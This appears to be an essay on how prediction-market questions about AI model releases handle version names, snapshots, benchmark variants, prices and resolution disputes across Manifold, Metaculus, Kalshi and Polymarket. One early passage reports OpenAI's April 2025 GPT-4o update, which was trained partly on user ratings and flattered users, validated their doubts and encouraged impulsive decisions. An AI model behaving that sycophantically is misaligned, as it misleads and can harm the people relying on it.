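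A question can also identify a model by its leaderboard entry. Traders in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* bet on which entry will be first on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Each contract specifies one entry, such as "Gemini-Exp-1206", and follows it if the leaderboard renames it. This rule doesn't cover new weights behind an unchanged entry, so traders depend on the leaderboard to list each snapshot separately. Polymarket's monthly version avoids the problem by paying out on the company instead of the model, as DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* points out.

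### GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o more often than Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usually with less notice. Its release notes list six updates to the model in ChatGPT from August 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five "major updates" since the launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's total seems to depend on which updates it considers major.

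Each of these updates involved new post-training, in which OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning to reward some kinds of response over others. The results varied in importance. In August 2024 OpenAI said the update was "not a new frontier-class model" and admitted that it couldn't describe exactly how the responses had changed. The update of 29 January 2025 moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and raised its scores in maths and science. That update might have changed the answer to a question about whether GPT-4o could describe an event from spring 2024 without searching the web.

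The best-known update, from 25 April 2025, lasted less than a week. For this version, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

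| Date in 2025 | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Until 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, as OpenAI rolled out the update |
| 25–27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with changed standing instructions |
| 28–29 April | Either version, as OpenAI reversed the update |
| After that | The earlier version again |

Two people who measured GPT-4o's flattery, one on 26 April and the other on 30 April, could have reported different results and both been correct. OpenAI did not draw attention to the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release note for 25 April mentioned only "subtle changes" to the responses. It later promised to announce even subtle changes and concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The alias chatgpt-4o-latest did not protect developers from later updates. After OpenAI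 reversed the update, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that the alias still followed whatever version ChatGPT was using.

In 2025 Google issued three previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with identifiers dated 25 March, 6 May and 5 June, before making the model generally available on 17 June. When the May preview came out, Google redirected requests for the March preview to it, so a dated identifier behaved like an alias. The answer to "When was Gemini 2.5 Pro released?" is March if a public preview counts and June if only general availability does. A benchmark question could refer to any of at least three versions.

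OpenAI now changes the number more often. According to Manifold's *Which Model numbers will OpenAI release as a flagship*, the company used to keep a name for a year and add new checkpoints every few months, but then started raising the number by 0.1 every month or two. It still updates some models without changing the number, as it did with GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

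Some changes don't involve training. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two settings, and accidentally reduced it at a third, called Extended. Until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT at the Extended setting was testing it with less thinking time than OpenAI intended.

### Detecting a change from outside

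*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model could change under one name. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In the best-known task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The models took the test with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

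| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4's score fell 32.9 points from March to June with the instruction to reason step by step, but only 8.6 points without it. The other 24.3 points came from the drop in the instruction's benefit, from 24.4 points in March to 0.1 in June. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, so the June snapshot was mostly skipping the steps. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

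The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Scientific American). Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's score would drop just as much if it merely switched from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "composite". They argued that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task, and that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

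The revised test supports about half of this. The June snapshot of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, but the March snapshot could not have scored 84% on a balanced set by always giving the same answer. The distinction between behaviour and capability still holds, because a model that skips its working may still be able to do it when prompted differently. A forecasting question that asks whether a model "can" do something should therefore say whether the resolver may try other prompts.

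Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two snapshots, because OpenAI offered both by date. Finding an unannounced change is harder. An outsider can put the same questions to an alias every week and watch the score, but scores vary by chance. If a model gets about 80% right, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs of 1,000 questions is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

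or 1.8 percentage points. A difference of less than about 3.5 points could easily be luck. The method would have caught GPT-4's fall on prime numbers but might miss many ordinary updates. A larger difference would show that something had changed, but the cause might be new weights, a different safety classifier or, as with GPT-5.2, less time to think. A resolver usually can't settle whether a company has changed a model unless the company says so.

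### Exclusions for promotions and snapshots

Question writers mostly avoid this problem by excluding updates based on how the company labels them. Polymarket's Gemini 3.2 rules excluded a "GA [general availability] promotion of an already-existing Preview model", such as Gemini 3.1 GA. This makes sense for a question about the next version number, since moving 3.1 out of preview doesn't produce a 3.2.

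By contrast, Polymarket's rules for a "new Gemini flagship", as copied by ClearMarket, counted reasoning-focused flagships that were "newly made generally available", and also gave Gemini 3.1 GA as the example. If Google had moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from preview to general availability that month, the flagship question could have resolved Yes while the 3.2 question stayed open. The flagship rule is harder to defend, because the public could already use the preview, and a reader of the title would hardly expect an existing model to count as a new one.

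Polymarket's rules for Grok 4.7 or higher have a broader exclusion, covering "any rollout, promotion, or snapshot" of Grok 4.6. This avoids arguments over whether a new date in an identifier means a new model. But a Grok 4.6 snapshot would not have counted either, even if it had improved as much as the October Claude.

Questions differ on whether specialised versions count. The Polymarket rules in Struct's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* counted task-specific models such as Codex, OpenAI's coding line, as well as small Mini and Nano models. Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new full-size, frontier model >5.2* excluded "minor patches, safety updates, or API-only variants (like GPT-5.2-Codex)". These rules are all workable, but a trader can't assume that a model counted in one market will count in another.

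### Where a minor update ends

The Manifold market on whether OpenAI would release a new GPT-5 model before 31 March 2026 is a good test of what counts as a "minor" update. Its rules counted specialised variants as new models, but not "minor updates, patches, or improvements to existing GPT-5 variants". The market resolved Yes the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI made several kinds of change around that time. The last two in the table came after the market resolved, but the rules still cover them.

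| Date in 2026 | Change | New model under the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | No |
| 22 January | New personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant | No |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes |
| 10 February | Better style and quality in GPT-5.2 Instant | No |
| 18 March | GPT-5.4 mini | Yes |

GPT-5.3-Codex was an easy case because it had a new number and, according to OpenAI, was the first model to combine the training methods of the Codex and GPT-5 lines. The rules depend little on a model's importance. GPT-5.4 mini would have counted even though ChatGPT used it mainly as a fallback for paying users who had reached their limits, and nobody could select it by name from the model menu.

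Under an equivalent rule for Claude in 2024, the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet would not have counted, because the rule excludes "improvements to existing" variants of any size and Anthropic had already released a Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule also excludes minor updates, but a trader could have argued that a gain of 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified was not minor. In practice, whether a release is a minor update or a new model depends on whether the company changes the name. This makes the rule easy to apply, but forecasters have to predict whether the company will change the name as well as what it will build.

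The Manifold question on models above 5.2 was written to give some weight to a release's importance, and its rules were hard to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had a higher number, a distinct name and a claim to improved capability, as the rules required. But the rules also gave GPT-5.2-Codex as an example of an excluded "API-only variant". That was a poor description of the Codex line, since OpenAI had launched the first GPT-5 Codex model in its coding tools in September 2025 and added it to the API eight days later. A strict reader could have said that GPT-5.3-Codex was not API-only and so was not excluded. Traders apparently relied on the example, because the market was still open at 36% on 23 February, 18 days after the release. OpenAI released the general-purpose GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, just after the deadline.

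Traders also asked about Codex on the Manifold question about a "GPT-5-level" model, although its rules counted anything that OpenAI placed in the GPT-5 family. The market was still open at 97% on 9 May. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by then, so the question's writer had probably not got round to resolving it.

A later version of the full-size question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new full-size, frontier model >5.4*, closed the gap by excluding "specialist or API-only variants" and adding worked examples. In one example, a GPT-5.5 Codex would not count because it was a specialist model.

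## Questions about what the next model will do

A forecaster who is wrong about which model will count as GPT-5 usually gets its release date wrong by some months. The mistake matters more when a question is about a test score or a price, because the resolver measures a different model from the one the forecaster had in mind. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 between May 2024 and August 2025, and any of them could have counted as the next model after GPT-4. Their scores on one science exam ranged from about 54% to 88% and did not rise with each release.

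### Matthew Barnett's "next major LLM"

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote several questions about how well OpenAI's next major large language model (LLM) would do on hard tests. One of them, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*, used GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. Experts in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for clear errors, so Barnett was asking whether the next model would match an expert. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with full web access, and GPT-4 scored 39%.

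Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* used SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and must edit the code to fix it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a fix has to pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set checks that the problem is fixed, and the other that the rest of the code still works.

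Both of Barnett's questions defined the "next major release" as OpenAI's next model to meet at least one of three criteria:

- **Name:** OpenAI's staff consistently call it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
- **Compute:** a credible source estimates that its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- **Poll:** more than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers consider it the successor to GPT-4, if Barnett takes a poll.

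This definition still works if the model has an unexpected name, since a huge model sold as "Orion" would have qualified on compute. But a model only has to meet one criterion, so a disappointing model also qualifies if it has the right name.

The table applies the name and compute criteria to five models. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the o1 score from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the o3 scores from Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3 o4-mini reasoning AI model*, and the GPT-5 scores from OpenAI's launch announcement. The SWE-bench scores are for the SWE-bench Verified subset.

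| Model, in order of release | Right name? | Over 10^26 operations? | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Probably not | 53.6% | 30.7% |
| o1 | No | Probably not | 77.3% | Not in the launch post |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | Probably | 71.4% | 38.0% |
| o3 | No | Probably not | 83.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Uncertain | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) | 74.9% |

The compute column is the least certain, because OpenAI doesn't publish these figures. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so Barnett's threshold was roughly five times that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives o3 as an example of a leading model that used less than three times GPT-4's compute. o1 presumably used less than o3, since OpenAI (2025) reported a tenfold increase in training compute for reinforcement learning while developing o3. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement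 mentioned the new abilities that come with "every new order of magnitude of compute". If that meant GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it used about twice the threshold.

Traders disagreed about whether a model without the right name could count. On a version of the question with a lower threshold, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy*, one trader wrote that o1 had settled the question by scoring 78.3%. Another replied that o1 was not a major release under the criteria. This second trader thought GPT-4o might win a poll that simply asked whether it was the successor to GPT-4, but that counting it would go against the spirit of the question. Barnett had a lot of control over the result, since the poll's wording and timing could decide whether a middling update counted as a new generation.

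Naming a model can also leave its score ambiguous. The first trader's figure, 78.3%, is the score OpenAI reported for o1-preview using the most common of 64 answers to each question. With one answer per question, o1-preview scored 73.3%, just under Barnett's 74%. The rules allowed "any method", so the higher figure would have counted.

### A Yes that the rules did not support

GPT-4.5 met the name criterion on 27 February 2025. Unless an earlier model had won a poll, GPT-4.5 was the next major release, and the 74% question should have resolved No because the model scored 71.4%. But the market was still open when GPT-5 came out. A trader then wrote that the question should resolve Yes because of GPT-5's performance, and it resolved Yes on 28 August.

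GPT-4.5 counted as a "major" release under Barnett's criteria, which defined the term and listed the model by name. Without that definition, one could argue that it was not major, because OpenAI released it as a research preview and called it "not a replacement for GPT‑4o".

A better argument relies on the words "any method". Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on a GPQA subset from 50.6% to 56.1%, and a similar gain would have taken GPT-4.5 to about 77%. But as written, the rules counted only what OpenAI documented in its first publication, which gave one figure, 71.4%, so No was the right answer.

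The Yes was still closer to what most readers wanted to know, because OpenAI's o1 had passed 74% in September 2024 and a No would have suggested that the company's models were still below expert level. The 70% version would have had the opposite problem, because GPT-4.5's first published score was just high enough for a Yes, while the 69.5% that OpenAI gave in April would have meant No.

*What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) avoided these problems by asking Metaculus forecasters only for the highest score, without naming a model. It resolved to 87.7% on 1 January 2025, nearly eight months before Barnett's question did.

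### The test can change as well as the model

With GPT-4.5 as the next major release, the SWE-bench question should have resolved No at 38.0%. With GPT-5, the 74.9% looks like an easy Yes, but Barnett had asked about the full SWE-bench, and OpenAI reported results on Verified. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 Verified tasks, so the number it solved was about

0.749 × 477 ≈ 357

A score above 50% on the full benchmark requires at least 1,148 solved tasks, so the published result could not show that GPT-5 had passed the threshold as written.

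OpenAI had a good reason to use the subset, since the tests in the full benchmark were often so specific that they could reject a correct fix. Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* asked its traders to choose between the two versions. OpenAI later stopped using Verified. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that a new analysis found major faults in the benchmark.

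Traders in Barnett's Manifold market worried more about how OpenAI would run the test. One asked whether "standard testing conditions" allowed any scaffolding, the software that lets a model open files, run code and try again. Another sold a bet on No, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. The market's probability of Yes was 65% at one point and 75% at another.

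GPQA also has several versions. OpenAI tested o1 on a subset called Diamond, while a commenter on Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* traced the experts' 74% score to an "extended" set. The commenter found no outside test of a model on that set and thought the question might be impossible to resolve. OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same Diamond questions as o1, and o1 beat them.

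In a third question by Barnett, the choice of model also determined which problems it had to solve. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* was about Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The model had to solve at least three of the first five puzzles published after its release. Those puzzles would date from after February 2025 if GPT-4.5 counted, and from after August 2025 if GPT-5 did.

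### The price of a new base model

*How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?* was meant to be about the price of a new base model, whatever OpenAI called it. A base model is a model that has finished pre-training, the main training run, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes it into a product. A company can make several products from one base model, including a reasoning model such as o1.

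The question opened on 3 June 2024, after OpenAI had said it was training a new frontier model. It used a weighted average of the prices for text going into the model and text coming out:

(output price + 2 × input price) / 3

Prices were per million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for. GPT-4 cost $40 and GPT-4o cost $8. Traders chose among five ranges.

In December a trader pointed out that o1-preview cost $15 for input and $60 for output, which gives exactly $30. The trader thought o1 might count because it came out three months after the question opened. The writer replied that o1 was, as far as anyone could tell, GPT-4o with more reinforcement learning, and that the question was about the new base model, Orion. The writer admitted that the original rules should have covered this case.

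The exclusion matched the purpose of the question, but the original text did not require it. That text counted any model that OpenAI clearly announced as "a more capable newer generation". The model would "ideally" come from the current training run, but it did not have to. OpenAI had restarted its numbering for o1, so o1 had a good claim to be a newer generation.

By early February 2025 the writer expected that OpenAI would never sell Orion directly, and planned to use the price of o3 instead, thinking that o3 was probably built on Orion. Traders on Manifold's *Is GPT-4.5 the base model for o3?* later put the chance that OpenAI would confirm this at 5%. One of them argued that o3 had followed o1 too quickly for OpenAI to have switched to a new base model, and that GPT-4.5 would have been very expensive to build on. Epoch AI's estimate that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute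 also makes GPT-4.5 an unlikely base. If o3 shared a base model with o1, it was an unsuitable substitute for the same reason that the writer had excluded o1.

The market about o3's base model would resolve only on an official statement from OpenAI. One commenter complained that the rules depended on an announcement even though the title was about a fact. If OpenAI said nothing, the market could not resolve to No, however strong the outside evidence was.

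OpenAI's roadmap of 12 February made the substitute unnecessary, and GPT-4.5 went on sale on 27 February at $75 for input and $150 for output. The average was

(150 + 2 × 75) / 3 = $100

This was exactly on the border between the $30–$100 and $100–$300 options. The writer chose the higher one, reasoning that because the lowest option was "<$30", each range had to include its lower limit and not its upper one. A trader who had assumed that $30–$100 included $100 objected. This was the last dispute, after months of discussion about which model counted.

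Price questions also need a rule for which model counts when several are released together. In the GPT-4.5 question, the writer decided in a comment that the most expensive model would count. Manifold's *What will the lowest initial API price of GPT-5 be?* used the cheapest version of GPT-5, so its answer could depend on whether a small model such as GPT-5 mini was a version of GPT-5 or a separate product. The problem has grown as OpenAI has offered more models. Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra costs almost half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so a question about the price of GPT-6.1 would have at least two possible answers.

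### If o4 became part of GPT-5

Questions about the o-series had to allow for a model that might be available only as part of another product. Manifold's *When will OpenAI announce o4?* required an official announcement that included information about the model's capabilities, but it did not require a release. One trader bet that there would be no o4, because OpenAI would build reasoning into GPT-5. The market's writer agreed that this would mean No, then asked what would happen if OpenAI published benchmark results for o4 but said that people could use it only through GPT-5. The two agreed that this would count as an announcement.

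Under the resulting rule, the answer was No if OpenAI simply made o4 part of GPT-5. It was Yes if OpenAI trained o4 separately and published results under that name, or if it trained o4 "on top of" GPT-5 and announced it. The rule's main strength is that a resolver never has to find out what is inside GPT-5. Its weakness is that the answer for the same reasoning model could change depending on whether OpenAI named it publicly.

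A later version of the question, Manifold's *When will OpenAI announce o4 (full)*, made clear that o4-mini would not count. One trader thought o4-mini's existence hinted at a full o4. Another expected OpenAI to number its future models GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5, but still gave o4 a 30–40% chance because the company changes its mind so often. OpenAI went from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5 without releasing a full o4.

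### Which part of GPT-5 a question measures

GPT-5 raised the same difficulty for questions about capability. OpenAI described it as a "unified system" with three main parts: a fast model for most requests, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". When users reach their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handle their requests. Pro subscribers could also use GPT-5 pro, which thinks for longer.

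Each part also has its own name, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* jokes that a launch meant to end the confusion over model names added several new ones.

A question such as "Will GPT-5 score above 74% on GPQA?" could therefore be about the fast model, the thinking model, GPT-5 pro or whichever model the router gives an ordinary user. The headline score of 88.4% was for GPT-5 pro. OpenAI's other launch scores came from models run at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

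The choice can change the answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fast model scores 55% and the thinking model 85%, and that the router sends a share *p* of the questions to the thinking model without regard to which ones it would get right. The system's score is then

*p* × 85% + (1 − *p*) × 55%

It passes 74% only if *p* is above 19/30, or about 63%. OpenAI also keeps training the router on data such as when users switch models, so *p* can change while the name and both models stay the same. A question about what OpenAI's technology can do should specify the best available configuration, while a question about what most people get from ChatGPT should specify the default settings.

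### Version numbers as a measure of compute

Before 2025, forecasters had a technical reason to care about GPT numbers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-number generation as for the one before. On that pattern, a model's number should be

4 + log(compute relative to GPT-4) / log(100)

A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would be GPT-5, and one with ten times would be GPT-4.5. Barnett's threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's compute, corresponds to roughly GPT-4.35. The compute and name criteria were therefore close when Barnett wrote them, and a model called GPT-5 should have met both easily.

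GPT-5 did not fit the pattern. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would put it below 4.5 on this scale. It might also have failed to meet Barnett's compute criterion.

Epoch AI explains that until 2024, companies typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable, and Epoch AI estimates that they cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. In its hypothetical example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

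New methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken too much time, experimental compute and training data while rivals were catching up. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

The finding is an estimate that covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. There is also no agreed way to count a large model's compute when a company uses that model to write training data for a smaller one.

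Some question writers still use model names to indicate size. Metaculus' *When will 75% accuracy be reached on LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios* (2025) specifies "a GPT-4.1 scale model by OpenAI", although OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1.

As a measure of capability, the number 5 holds up much better. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared the models' time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On a logarithmic scale the second step was

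ln(25) / ln(36) ≈ 0.90

or about 90% as large as the first. By capability GPT-5 would be GPT-4.9, while by compute it would be below GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also found large gains on other benchmarks, but it chose tests on which the older model had struggled, and it warns that this kind of comparison is subjective.

The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, described the consensus among trusted testers at launch as "meh" and the model as an incremental improvement. This is consistent with the 25-fold gain, because those testers were comparing GPT-5 with models they already had, such as o3, rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI had already released much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 under other names.

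### Gary Marcus and the missing GPT-5 of 2024

In March 2024 Gary Marcus made seven predictions for the year. One was that there would be "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, but it released o1 and, in December, announced o3. Marcus was right if the words in brackets define "no massive advance". If they only give examples, the answer depends on whether o1 or o3 counts as a massive advance.

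In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3. On this reading, GPT-5 was the standard for comparison. Many people had expected it to arrive during 2024, Marcus had publicly disagreed, and OpenAI had produced nothing it thought deserved the name.

Critics read the words in brackets as an example of a massive advance rather than a definition of one. They argue that reasoning models were such an advance, so the prediction failed even though the name never appeared. OpenAI's scores give them a strong case. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for high-school students, and o1 solved 74.4%.

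The critics can also point out how much the first reading depends on branding. *GPT-5*, a running log of news about the model, quotes a talk Altman gave on the day o1-preview came out. Altman said OpenAI had considered calling o1 GPT-5 but decided it was a new paradigm with different strengths. If OpenAI had released the same model as GPT-5, the "no GPT-5" part of the prediction would have been false, and Barnett's 74% question would have resolved Yes in 2024.

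Marcus could still have pointed to the words "or disappointing". They make the prediction depend less on the model's name but also make it much harder to prove wrong, since any GPT-5 will disappoint somebody.

Marcus can reasonably be defended on capability too. In the same review, Marcus defined a "GPT-5 level" model as one that the community would judge a huge leap "across the board", and argued that o1 was only slightly better than GPT-4 in many areas. OpenAI's own tests partly support this, because people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. The asterisk for o3 was also fair, because nobody could assume that the public would get the model behind the December scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports OpenAI's confirmation that the o3 released in April 2025 was not the version tested in December.

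Marcus deserves full credit for the forecast about OpenAI's product. The critics have the better case on capability, because the 2024 prediction did not require an advance to be across the board. That condition appeared in the review, after o1 and o3, as part of a forecast for 2025.

Marcus made a new forecast, with low confidence, that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025 either. By then Marcus had distinguished that level from the name "GPT-5", so the release of a model with that name in August did not settle the forecast. A resolver would have had to decide whether the community saw a huge leap across the board, and the testers Wildeford followed did not see one.

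## Who decides, and rulings made while a question is open

Gary Marcus graded his own "no GPT-5" prediction, and critics could object but not overrule him. Manifold is the forecasting platform closest to this arrangement, because the person who writes a question normally resolves it. Metaculus and Kalshi leave the decision to staff, and on Polymarket it can go to a vote. These differences matter most when a company releases a model that only arguably fits the name in a question.

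### How each platform decides whether a model counts

The writer of a Manifold question may consult anything when resolving it, including their memory of what the question was for. Manifold lets its moderators correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria, but they may only comment on one that is defensible, "even if poorly". A writer who profits from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Moderators would probably have let the Yes resolution of Matthew Barnett's 74% question stand, because the words "any method" gave it some defence.

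If the writer of an unclear question has disappeared, moderators try to reach them, for months if necessary. If that fails, three moderators must all agree on one reading, or they cancel the market.

Question authors have no such power on Metaculus, where *Question Writing* tells them to leave the decision to administrators. The site normally rejects any question that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which favours names over technical definitions. An administrator can check in a minute whether OpenAI has released something called GPT-5, but could spend days working out whether a model has a new base.

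Administrators resolve a question using its resolution criteria and, except in rare cases, ignore the background section, where an author might have explained the question's purpose. Besides annulling a question, Metaculus can resolve it as "Ambiguous", which leaves it unscored. This applies when nobody can establish the facts, for instance if OpenAI never disclosed which base model o3 used. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group who decides the outcome. A council would suit a question about whether one model is the "successor" to another.

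Kalshi relies more on the company that makes the model. In Kalshi's template for release dates, the company is the "Source Agency", and the outcome is whatever that source documents when the contract expires. A newspaper's opinion that another model was really Grok 5 would have no formal weight, and neither would the contract writer's intentions. Kalshi says its staff take from one hour to more than twelve to determine an outcome. They can start a review before paying out, and Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee.

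Polymarket has the longest procedure:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts the usual $750 bond.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount.
3. A first challenge leads to a new proposal and another two hours.
4. A second challenge opens a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which people submit evidence on the Discord server of UMA, the organisation behind the voting token.
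5. UMA token holders vote for about 48 hours.

A fully disputed question takes four to six days to resolve. Voters submit hidden votes and reveal them later (a "commit-reveal" method), so nobody can copy the early voters. Those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In practice, "incorrectly" means against the final result, so each voter has a reason to choose the reading that other voters will find most obvious, usually the plainest reading of the text.

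Polymarket says that anyone can make a proposal, but this may no longer be true of every question. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a newer version of the system that can restrict proposals to approved accounts, and ClearMarket lists "Whitelisted Proposers" for Polymarket's question on Grok 5.

A proposer who wants a Yes resolution has to show that the released model is the one the rules refer to. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) opened on 1 August, the day OpenAI mentioned an unreleased model named Astra. Under its rules, any model with that name qualified, as did any model that OpenAI or "a consensus of credible reporting" confirmed to be the same one. A product called only GPT-6 would have needed such confirmation. OpenAI then named the model GPT-6 Astra, so the proposer didn't need it.

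| Platform | Who decides | What they may consult | If the text doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | The question's writer | Anything, including the writer's intent | The writer's judgement |
| Metaculus | Administrators | The criteria and public facts | Annulment |
| Kalshi | Staff | The contract and the company's own information | A review by Kalshi |
| Polymarket | Proposers, then UMA voters | The rules, added notes, company statements and the press | A vote |

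### Voters with money on the outcome

Polymarket's website calls UMA token holders "an impartial arbiter". Barron's (2026) checked a random sample of 50 predictions that went to a UMA vote during a four-month period. In 36, some voters also had bets on the market, and they always voted the way they had bet. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) says that holders of large amounts of UMA can influence resolutions.

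The match between bets and votes doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who sincerely reads the rules as a Yes will probably bet and vote Yes. But observers can't tell a sincere voter from a self-interested one, and they would normally expect a Metaculus administrator or a judge to have no stake in the outcome.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had five language models settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before each vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, gave the same answer as the voters on 232 of them, or about 90%. This is some reassurance that voters with a stake in the outcome don't often force through strange readings, since that should have made the results harder for an outside reader to predict.

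### Changing rulings on the price of GPT-4.5

The question *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?* was meant to cover OpenAI's next base model, but its rules didn't say so clearly. Over several months, its writer settled in comments which model would count, and an AI tool summarised those comments as notes in the question's description.

| Date of note | Which price would count |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | A new base model's, and not that of o1 |
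| 1 February 2025 | o3's if available, or ideally Orion's |
| 12 February 2025 | The first announced price of GPT-4.5, also known as Orion |

In *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, the question's writer was "leaning towards" extending the market and using o3, but the AI summary in the note of 1 February presented both as decided. A trader who read only the notes could have bet on a rule the writer had not yet adopted.

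The people asking for rulings had bet on the question. The trader who suggested o1 had bought 5,750 mana of the $30–$100 option, which o1's price would have favoured. Another trader had earlier proposed the much cheaper GPT-4o, and had just put 2,000 mana on "under $30". The trader who replied that GPT-4o was older than the question had 1,000 mana on $30–$100. They may all have believed what they wrote, but any ruling would have paid some of them at the expense of others.

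After the February rulings, the $100–$300 option, which eventually won, was still at 6%. The writer had settled which model counted, but traders still had to forecast its price.

### The note on Gemini 3.2

Polymarket calls its clarifications "Additional context". It publishes them on a blockchain, asks voters to consider them, and promises that they will not change "the fundamental intent of the question". Traders can request a clarification on Discord.

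The note on Gemini 3.2 stayed within these limits, because Polymarket based it on the original rule's open-ended list of examples. Still, by confirming that a Gemini 3.5 would count, it must have moved some money. The rise in the price of a Yes share when a note confirms the wider of two readings is

(1 − *q*) × P(a release that counts only under the wider reading)

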